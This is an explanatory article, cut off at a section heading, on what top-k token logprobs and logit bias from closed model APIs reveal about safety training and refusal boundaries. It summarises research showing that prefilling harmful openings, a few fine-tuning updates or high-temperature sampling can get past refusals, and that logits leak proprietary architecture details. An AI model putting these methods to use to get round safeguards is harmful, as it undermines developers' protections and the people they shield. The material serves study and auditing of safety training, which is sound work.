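# What exposed token probabilities reveal about a closed model's safety training

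## What are token probabilities, and what is safety training?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it uses these probabilities to pick one. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private and outsiders can use the model only through a provider's interface. Most interfaces return only text, but some also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step.

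Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and to behave in certain ways. This safety training changes a model's weights, which changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens. A customer who sees even a few of these probabilities can learn things that the text reveals slowly or not at all, such as how close the model came to refusing a request that it answered.

### From internal vector to token

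When a model receives a request, its network turns all the text so far into a single list of numbers, the internal vector *h*, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The model then multiplies *h* by its output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, called a logit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) write this step as ℓ = *Wh* in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

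A model produces many more logits than its internal vector has numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the LLaMA models, whose internal vectors hold between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers and whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. Because the logits are computed from a much shorter vector, they cannot all vary freely, and this limit makes the hidden dimension measurable from outside.

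Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)), where the sum runs over every token j

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens might produce the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these logits add up to 11.475.

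| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | −0.440 |
| Yes | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | −1.440 |
| Well | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | −2.440 |
| Sorry | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −3.440 |

The last column holds the logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower numbers mean less likely tokens. Each logprob here equals the logit minus 2.440, the natural logarithm of 11.475. The gaps between tokens are therefore the same for logits and logprobs, so "Sure" is exactly 1 higher than "Yes" in both columns.

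The probabilities don't preserve the absolute level of the logits, however. Adding 10 to all four gives 12, 11, 10 and 9, and multiplies every exponential by about 22,026. The sum grows by the same factor, so the division cancels it and the probabilities do not change. A customer who receives logprobs can calculate the difference between two logits but not their actual values. This loses little information, since only the differences affect what the model writes.

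The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The toy model opens with "Sure" about 64 times in 100 and with "Sorry" about 3 times. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation with a new internal vector and new logits, so a 200-token response comes from 200 separate distributions. A reader sees only the tokens that were drawn, not their probabilities, and can easily miss rare outcomes. If ten people each sent the toy model the same request, there would be a 72% chance that none of them got a response opening with "Sorry".

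Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before applying softmax. At *T* = 0.5, the toy model's probability for "Sure" rises to 0.865 and its probability for "Sorry" falls to 0.002; at *T* = 2, they are 0.455 and 0.102. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, lists the allowed range as 0 to 2. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs at *T* = 1. Under that definition, a customer's choice of temperature affects which token is drawn but not the logprobs.

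### What the customer receives

Interfaces that return logprobs almost always return them only for the *k* most likely tokens (the top *k*). OpenAI caps *k* at 20, and Chauvin and colleagues found values between 5 and 20 across the endpoints they surveyed (an endpoint is one model served by one provider at one address).

If the toy model's provider set *k* to 2, the customer would receive "Sure" at −0.440 and "Yes" at −1.440. These log probabilities convert to probabilities of 0.644 and 0.237, which leaves 0.119 for all other tokens. The customer can conclude that no missing token has a probability above 0.119, but cannot tell how "Well" and "Sorry" divide that remainder. Without knowing the vocabulary, the customer cannot even tell that "Sorry" is a candidate. With a real vocabulary, the remainder covers tens of thousands of tokens. A refusal may therefore have a small probability without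 appearing in the list.

Logit bias can bring such a token into view. This setting lets the customer add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. OpenAI accepts numbers from −100 to 100, and the two extremes in effect ban a token or force it. Suppose the customer adds 5 to "Sorry". Its logit goes from −1 to 4, and the top two are now "Sorry" at −0.185 and "Sure" at −2.185. "Sorry" leads by 2. Take away the 5 that the customer added and it trails by 3, and since "Sure" originally stood at −0.440, the original logprob of "Sorry" must be −3.440, or 3.2%. That is the figure the list of two left out. Finlayson and colleagues state the general rule, with β for the bias and a prime for values after biasing:

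log p(i) = log p′(i) − β − log p′(top) + log p(top)

The calculation depends on the provider computing its logprobs after adding the bias. Where the returned logprobs ignore the bias, it fails.

Real logprobs, unlike the toy ones, also vary when the same request is repeated. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that each token's logprob varied around an average. Providers process many customers' requests in batches and send successive requests to different processors, and both practices slightly alter the arithmetic. A single reading is therefore an estimate, and comparing two small differences requires repeating the request and averaging the results.

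### How developers teach a model to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in many styles, but it has not yet learned which requests to refuse. It learns this in post-training, which the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

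In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good responses, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of those responses more probable. If the toy model's request had been harmful, such training might raise the logit of "Sorry" from −1 to 3. The probability of "Sorry" would rise from 0.032 to 0.644, and that of "Sure" would fall from 0.644 to 0.237 even though its logit had not changed.

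In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, people or other AI models score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes both stages for one closed model. xAI first fine-tuned the model on responses that reason about its refusal policy. It then applied reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests together "to improve the refusal boundary", the division between requests a model tends to answer and requests it tends to refuse. xAI presumably included the harmless requests because it also wants the model not to refuse questions that are merely sensitive or controversial. A separate language model rated how bad undesirable behaviour was, and worse ratings led to lower rewards. That part of the training also covered conduct such as deception, so refusals are only one of its results, though the easiest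 to recognise.

The definition of the boundary includes "tends to" because each token is a random draw, so a request close to the boundary can get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. The boundary also shifts with the setting. On xAI's own collection of several thousand harmful requests in ordinary chat, Grok 4.20's compliance rate was 0.00, rounded to two decimal places. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model carries out malicious tasks with tools, the rate was 0.30. For certain domains, xAI uses methods similar to safe-completion training, which aims for a safe response instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. A model trained this way may give a general answer but leave out the dangerous detail, and an outsider looking for the opening words of a refusal would miss the omission.

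### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal that reaches the customer may come from a safeguard other than safety training. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a coding model with three separate safeguards: training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt, and filters on incoming requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly lists refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers, and detection of misuse after the fact.

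Refusals that the model learned in training are in its weights. They affect the logits directly, and so they can show in the logprobs.

A system prompt is text that the provider or customer places before the conversation. The model processes it like any other text, so an instruction to refuse also changes the logits and can show in the logprobs. This effect is hard to distinguish from what the model learned in training. For example, xAI inserts its safety prompt before every conversation, adds the customer's own system message after it, and reports that the model refuses far more harmful requests with the policy in the prompt. xAI also trained the model with this prompt in place, which reduced the amount of training it needed. The prompt and the training therefore work together, and a customer who can never remove the prompt can measure only their combined effect.

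A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or a response as acceptable or not. It sits outside the model that writes the answer, so its verdict does not pass through the model's softmax. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a refusal by a classifier is marked with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which the classifier acts before the model produces any output. The response is empty and the output token count is zero, so there are no token probabilities. A classifier can also interrupt a response partway through. The probabilities of the tokens the model had already written might show no hint of a refusal, because the model was not refusing.

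Customers can also ask Anthropic to pass a blocked request to another Claude model automatically. A field in the reply shows which model answered, and an outsider who overlooked it would attribute one model's behaviour to another. The same mistake would make any interpretation of token probabilities unreliable on a service that switched models without notice.

An empty response with a marker is easy to classify. Other providers may return a stock sentence instead, and the text alone does not show whether the model or a filter produced it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testers cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

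### Three levels of access

Casper and colleagues borrow their terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and examine outputs. With white-box access, they can also fine-tune the model and see the whole system, including the network's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access is anything in between, and their examples include access to the probabilities from which the software samples tokens. They stress that grey-box access covers a wide range. A customer who gets five logprobs per token is near the black-box end.

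Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also put logprobs and logits under grey-box access. They say that evaluators can use these numbers to estimate how a model tends to behave directly instead of sampling repeatedly, but that the numbers can also expose architectural details, which is a risk for developers. The categories are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for higher levels of access. Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" for commercial models that do return logprobs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that deploys another firm's model and holds its logs and prompts but not its weights. For closed models with exposed probabilities,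 the useful definition is Casper and colleagues' one, which is access to text and some numerical outputs without the weights.

Outsiders with this kind of access have tried to infer a model's refusal boundary, its hidden dimension, and whether someone has fine-tuned it. These differ in how much they reveal about safety training. Safety training produces the refusal boundary, so evidence about the boundary bears directly on the training, unless prompts or classifiers cause the refusals. The hidden dimension, which developers choose before pretraining, is a clue to the model's size but reveals almost nothing about what the model will refuse. Fine-tuning falls in between. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, but so is training a model to write better code, and a shift in the probabilities can show that something changed without showing the purpose of the change.

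## What traces does safety training leave in the probabilities?

An outsider who could see a model's probabilities before and after safety training could measure how much more or less likely each answer became. For one common kind of training, the size of the change also shows how strongly the training favoured one answer over another.

### From a change in probability to a reward

The score that an answer earns in reinforcement learning is called its reward. A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as:

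average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average of the log ratio, log(tuned probability / reference probability), over the answers that the tuned model gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The toy model with four tokens shows the calculation for a single token. Its safety training raised the logprob of "Sorry" by 3, bringing its probability to 0.644, and lowered the other three logprobs by 1 each, leaving those tokens a combined probability of 0.356. The divergence is therefore 0.644 × 3 − 0.356 × 1, or 1.58. It would be 0 if training had changed nothing.

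For a given prompt, the best possible tuned model gives each answer *y* this probability:

tuned(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over every possible answer. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this distribution the target, the quantity being maximised equals β log Z − β × KL(tuned ‖ target). The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and the divergence is zero when the tuned model matches the target and positive otherwise, so the maximum is reached only when the tuned model matches the target.

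Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(y) = β × log(tuned(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z

Z is impractical to calculate because it covers every possible answer. However, it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β × (log ratio of y₁ − log ratio of y₂)

Suppose β is 0.1 and a harmful request has a short refusal and a short compliant answer. The logprob of a whole answer is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

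| Answer | Logprob before | Logprob after | Log ratio | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −9 | −0.1 | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| Compliant answer | −2 | −7 | −5.0 | −0.50 |

The implied reward gap is 0.89 + 0.50 = 1.39 in favour of refusing. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human preferences that Rafailov and colleagues use, a gap of 1.39 means raters would prefer the refusal about 80% of the time. That moderate preference multiplied the odds of refusing over complying by about a million, because dividing by a small β magnifies differences in reward.

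Even with every logprob available, someone who doesn't know β can tell which answer earned more reward but not how much more. If β were 0.5, the same logprobs would imply a reward gap of 6.95 and near-unanimous raters. The log ratios also can't show whether training rewarded refusing one request more than refusing another, because the Z term differs between prompts.

### Why this rarely works on a closed model

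The calculation needs the reference model, which providers of closed models rarely offer. Without it, an outsider sees only the log probabilities after training. A refusal at −0.1 might have started at −9, or at −0.2 because the reference model already refused, and these starting points imply very different rewards. Access to the base model would not fully solve the problem, because the reference in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe is the model after supervised fine-tuning.

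Developers also train in several stages. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used three, with the model from each stage serving as the reference for the next. If every stage reached its optimum, the log ratio between the final model and the starting model would combine three rewards, which could not be separated using those two models alone. Kumar and colleagues left the reference out when they compared training methods because the changing reference would have made the comparisons misleading. In a commercial model, later stages may reward helpfulness or coding, which have little to do with safety.

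Finally, the derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum. Developers stop earlier, sometimes on purpose. Kumar and colleagues cut one model's training from five passes through the data per stage to four because the fifth slightly lowered its output quality. When training stops early, the log ratio depends on the stopping point as well as the reward.

Some of these obstacles remain even when a model's weights are public. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, note that the makers of several open models have not disclosed the data or procedures behind their official instruction-tuned versions. But researchers can compare the base and tuned versions of an open model, and most of what they know about the traces of safety training comes from these comparisons.

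### Where in an answer the change falls

An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so one token can account for most of it. In the worked example, the logprob of "Sorry" might have risen from −8.5 to −0.08, and that of the remaining words from −0.5 to −0.02. "Sorry" would then contribute 8.42 of the total 8.9. The remaining words would contribute little because even a model without safety training tends to continue an apology as an apology.

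In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared an open base model with its tuned version. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token, then checked where the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often matters of style, such as "Thank" and "Here", or signs of caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The two models' predictions grew more alike as an answer went on.

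Lin and colleagues studied mostly ordinary requests, so their figures combine the effects of safety training with those of training in tone and format. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied harmful requests specifically in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had broken, then measured the divergence between base and tuned models at each token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

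Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then supplied such openings to the base models, which had received no safety training. When answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma model. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely.

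When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-tuned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Only six updates on 100 harmful examples undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, raising its rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. These updates changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the answer.

Models may refuse at the start of an answer because their training data does. People who write example refusals for training put the refusal first and almost never write an answer that starts to help and then stops. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) traces the pattern to this habit and reports that 478 of 480 refusals from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained their refusal words within the first five tokens. Qi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can strengthen the pattern. The model learns from rewards on its own answers,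 and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a cause within the training process, which is that the training signal is concentrated on early tokens and weakens along the answer.

### Newer training methods reach further

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024 and are easy to overinterpret. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a style. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the evidence fits this view for some models but argues that it does not show that training affects only style. Later measurements support the survey's caution.

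Kumar and colleagues trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without their built-in safeguards. They used direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then measured how much training had lowered the logprob of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Even standard training had a clear effect well beyond the opening words. Between positions 20 and 100, it lowered the logprob by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Their three-stage method lowered it by 9.0, which makes a typical token about 8,000 times less likely.

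Models that reason before answering can show a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a training method for such models in which the divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts and very low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and then commit to a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards.

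If the provider of a model like the one in *ShallowDefend* returned only the text after the decision, the customer would miss the part where safety training had the most effect. An outsider reading a closed model's logprobs therefore cannot assume that the first visible token shows that effect, and a small change there would not prove that the training was weak.

### What the first token shows

Where safety training acts on the opening, it can also affect how certain the model is about its first token. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is the sum of each token's probability multiplied by its logprob, with the sign reversed. An entropy of 0 means one token is certain, and higher values mean the probability is more spread out.

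Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests gave a reason, preceded in one version of the training data by a stock refusal. Llama-3.1-8B had lower first-token entropy when trained with the stock refusal than without it, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that looked harmful, such as how to shoot a good photo.

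Low entropy did not mean better judgement, however. Both versions complied with only 2% of the requests in one harmful set, and with 2% and 6% in another. On a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the model trained on stock refusals complied with 39% and the one trained on reasons alone with 71%. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", compliance on the harmless set was still only 44%. A fixed opening seems to make a model refuse too readily even when the opening is not a refusal.

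Entropy also ignores which token is likely. The toy model has an entropy of 0.95 before and after its safety training, because training only reassigned the same four probabilities to different tokens. A customer who wants to detect refusals therefore needs the tokens as well as the shape of the distribution. A top-20 list gives a good estimate of the entropy only when those 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability.

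A model that refuses a prompt at low temperature can still have a substantial chance of responding differently when the temperature is raised. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) had seven open models choose the most likely token at every step and recorded which of 2,650 prompts the models refused. The researchers then drew ten random answers to each prompt at a temperature of 2.0, discarding the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the answers to previously refused prompts were still refusals. But depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

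The wording of the refusals was less stable than the refusals themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 harmful prompts in one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of samples departed from the model's usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those used other refusal wording. Even so, about 93% of answers to the 91 prompts were still refusals. The opening words are a useful sign of this model's safety training, but the refusal does not depend entirely on them.

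Howard and colleagues found a likely reason inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier separated prompts the model would refuse from those it would not, scoring 0.992 to 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Customers of a closed model cannot see this internal activity, but the first output token's probabilities come from the same computation and may carry some of the same information.

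### How much a short list retains

In *What do your logits know?*, Apple researchers Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's internal information can be recovered from the logits of its most likely tokens. They tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a particular object. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover other details of the picture from the logits for that word. They also imitated a commercial interface by keeping only the 20 highest logits and replacing each of the others with the lowest of those 20.

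In one set of experiments, the pictures showed simple computer-generated shapes in eight colours. These are the shares of cases in which a probe identified the colour of the object in question:

| What the probe could use | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated top-20 list | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
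| Roughly 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Best internal layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Probes recovered the colour as well from a few hundred logits as from the model's internal activity. The simulated top-20 list revealed much less, but still far more than a "yes" or "no" alone. The colour was easier to recover when the question mentioned it, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes could also recover details that the question left out. Details of other objects in the picture were much harder to recover from the top-20 list, and accuracy was close to chance on most measures. The probes did better than chance with as few as 100 training examples and stopped improving much after about 5,000, which is a practical number of requests for a paying customer.

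The experiment concerned details of images, not safety training, and it used logits, which carry slightly more information than the logprobs that customers receive. Still, the result makes it plausible that a top-20 list contains traces of how a model has interpreted a request, including traces that never appear in its answer. To find traces of safety training in the same way, an outsider would need examples with known answers to train the probe on, such as lists from models whose safety training is already documented, but closed models seldom come with that documentation.

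## Can the first token show where a model starts to refuse?

Safety training often affects the opening words of an answer most, so the probabilities of the first token can show how likely a refusal is before the model writes one. An outsider needs to know this likelihood to find requests near the refusal boundary.

### A score built from refusal openings

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, needed a quick way to check whether open chat models would refuse a request without generating a full answer each time. They noticed that each model starts its refusals with a few stock phrases, so they listed the tokens that begin those phrases and added up their probabilities:

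refusal score = Σ p(t), where the sum runs over every token t in the refusal set

If the refusal set of the toy model contains only "Sorry", its score is 0.032 before safety training and 0.644 afterwards. Arditi and colleagues then converted the score into log-odds:

log-odds = log(refusal score / (1 − refusal score))

Log-odds of 0 mean a refusal opening is as likely as not, and positive values mean it is more likely than not. Training raised the toy model's log-odds from −3.41 to 0.59, a rise of exactly 4, which is the amount it added to the logit of "Sorry". Adding another 4 to that logit would raise the log-odds by 4 again but would raise the score only from 0.644 to 0.990, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

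For four of the five model families, the refusal set contained only "I", the first token of "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For the Qwen models, it also contained "As", from "As an AI". The researchers used the log-odds to clean their test data, removing harmful requests that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0.

The log-odds are most useful for requests that all produce the same visible refusal. Suppose an outsider sends each of three requests to a model ten times:

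| Refusal score | Log-odds | Chance that all ten responses open with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 99.999% |

The first request is 10,000 times more likely than the third to get an opening other than a refusal, but the outsider will probably see 30 refusals and conclude that the model treats the requests alike. Models also differ from one another in this way. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, compared four open models that gave no harmful answers to a set of harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. They found that the hidden probability of a harmful answer differed about a hundredfold between the models.

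### What it costs to do without probabilities

An outsider who sees only text has to send the same request many times and count the results. If a model answers a request with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing only refusals in *n* attempts is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 attempts. In general, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer is about 3 divided by the probability of an answer. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 attempts in this example.

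With logprobs, a customer can read the probability of an unlikely opening from a single query, if the opening is in the returned list. A probability of 0.001, for example, appears as a logprob of −6.91. The opening will usually be listed when a refusal is nearly certain. If "I" has a probability of 0.99, only 0.01 remains for all other tokens, so at most ten of them can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and a top-20 list must include them all.

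The logprob, however, covers only the opening of the response. To get the probability that the model answers rather than refuses, one would have to multiply the probability of each opening by the chance that an answer follows it, then add up the results. This is necessary because an unusual opening, such as "Unfortunately", can still lead to a refusal.

Repeated sampling is adequate for coarser questions, such as whether a model usually refuses or usually answers a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and that ten or more give 98% reliability. However, ten responses have only a 1% chance of including an outcome with a probability of 0.001.

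### When a refusal opening is missing from the list

If a refusal opening does not appear in a top-20 list, the customer can still work out how likely it could be. It cannot be more likely than the 20th token, and it cannot exceed the probability left over after adding up the list:

p(unlisted) ≤ min(p(20th token), 1 − Σ p(listed))

If a list shows the 20 most likely tokens, an unlisted token cannot have a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%, because at least 20 others are as likely. For a list of five, the limit is 1/6, or 16.7%. The probability of the last listed token often sets a much lower limit. For example, if the 20th token has a logprob of −9.2, no unlisted token has a probability above about 0.0001. Several unlisted refusal openings could each be that likely if their total does not exceed the probability left over from the listed tokens.

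Tokens missing from the returned list still have probabilities above 0. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, the researchers received only five tokens per position from GPT-4o and gave missing answer options a probability of 0. They acknowledged that the true values were higher but expected little effect on their findings, since the missing options were the least likely ones. Using 0 for missing tokens would make the log-odds useless, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

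It is safer to calculate a range for the log-odds of refusal. Suppose the listed refusal openings add up to 0.990 and the other listed tokens to 0.008, which leaves 0.002 unlisted. If none of the unlisted probability belongs to refusals, the log-odds are log(0.990/0.010), or 4.60. If all of it does, they are log(0.992/0.008), or 4.82. The range is narrow because the list contains most of the probability of both refusal openings and other tokens. If the list contains no refusal openings, the customer gets only an upper limit on the log-odds and cannot tell a request that the model would refuse once in 20,000 attempts from one that it would practically never refuse. Logit bias can then bring a missing refusal token into the list, if the provider calculates logprobs after adding the bias.

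### Classifying refusals from 20 logprobs

Kainan and Zychlinski's *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) tested first-token logprobs on two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The aim was to save computing costs by recognising stock replies before a model had finished writing them. They sorted about 3,000 chats into four classes: refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. The refusal class came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and the ordinary class largely from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Some chats had a single message, while others included an earlier exchange, sometimes with a harmful request following a harmless one.

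The researchers recorded the logprobs for the first response token in each chat. Small open models supplied a value for every token in the vocabulary. The two closed models returned only 20 values, so the researchers filled in those tokens' positions in the vocabulary list and had no values for the rest.

They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new list the most common class among the three labelled examples most similar to it. This method needs no handmade set of refusal tokens, because the labelled examples show which tokens matter. The researchers split the chats into five parts and tested the classifier on each part, using the other four as examples. They reported an F1 score for each class. This score combines the share of chats assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's chats that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.

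| Model | Logprobs used | F1 score for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Whole vocabulary | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole vocabulary | 0.998 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Whole vocabulary | 0.997 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Top 20 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4o | Top 20 | 0.987 |

A list of 20 logprobs was therefore almost as good as a full list for this task, although the comparison is between different models. This is direct evidence that customers of at least two closed models could detect likely refusals from a single token's logprobs.

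The test was easy, though, because AdvBench prompts are plainly harmful and Alpaca prompts are plainly ordinary. A program that read only the prompts could probably separate most of them too. Each chat was also labelled by the source of its prompt, so if GPT-4o had answered an AdvBench prompt, the chat would still have counted as a refusal. The classifier chooses a class by a vote of three neighbours, which does not measure how close a request is to the boundary. Kainan and Zychlinski showed that refusals of clear cases have a recognisable signature, but they did not test whether first-token logprobs can rank close cases correctly.

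### Reading more than the first token

The most common refusal opening in Arditi and colleagues' sets, "I", also begins many ordinary answers. In one example from their paper, a modified Llama model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat. Its answer began "I'm happy to help!" and then corrected the mistake. Judged by the first token alone, this answer looks the same as one that begins "I cannot".

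A whole phrase is more specific than its first token. Its logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines refusal probability as the sum of the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases. That list includes "No,", which is also a normal way to answer a question. If a list contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", the longer phrase is counted twice, because every response that opens with it also opens with "I cannot".

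Phrase probabilities also favour short phrases, since each additional token can only lower the probability. To deal with this, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) divides each phrase's logprob by its number of tokens and uses the highest result. This makes languages easier to compare, but the resulting score is not the probability of any event. The list of refusal phrases must also cover the language of the response. That paper's list includes "Samahani", a Swahili apology that an English list would miss.

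The logprob of a refusal sentence can reveal a model's shift toward refusal that isn't visible in its responses. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 658 harmless requests and a reworded version of each. An open safety-trained model gave no detectable refusal to either version. The researchers calculated the model's logprob for "I can't fulfill that request." as a response to each version. The average rose from −24.5 for the original requests to −8.4 for the reworded ones.

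Subtracting the logprobs that the researchers report for "I" and "I can't" shows where the increase came from:

| Part of the sentence | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| "can't", after "I" | −10.6 | −4.5 | +6.1 |
| The rest, after "I can't" | −2.2 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Whole sentence | −24.5 | −8.4 | +16.1 |

For a typical request, the refusal sentence became about 10 million times more likely, from roughly one in 44 billion to one in 4,300. Even then, an outsider would need about 13,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing this exact sentence at least once. The probability of the rest of the sentence, given its first token, hardly changed, which fits the earlier finding that a model tends to complete a refusal once it has started one.

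The table also shows that the probability of "I" can greatly overstate how often a model refuses. For a typical reworded request, a score based on "I" alone would put the refusal rate at about 25%, the probability of that token. But "can't" followed "I" with a probability of only about 1%, so most answers starting with "I" must have continued in some other way. Other refusal wordings would add to that 1%, but the gap is large.

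The experiment has two limitations. The researchers chose the rewordings because they made this sentence more likely, so the increase was expected. They also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss unusually worded refusals. The diagnostic still shows that two requests can both get an ordinary answer even when a particular refusal was far more likely for one than for the other.

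A customer of a closed model can't always repeat this measurement, because it requires the probabilities of words that the model didn't write. Sampling several responses can provide some of this information. If "I" has a probability of 25%, about one response in four will start with it, and the list for the second token of that response shows how likely "can't" or "cannot" is after "I".

### How well the score predicts actual refusals

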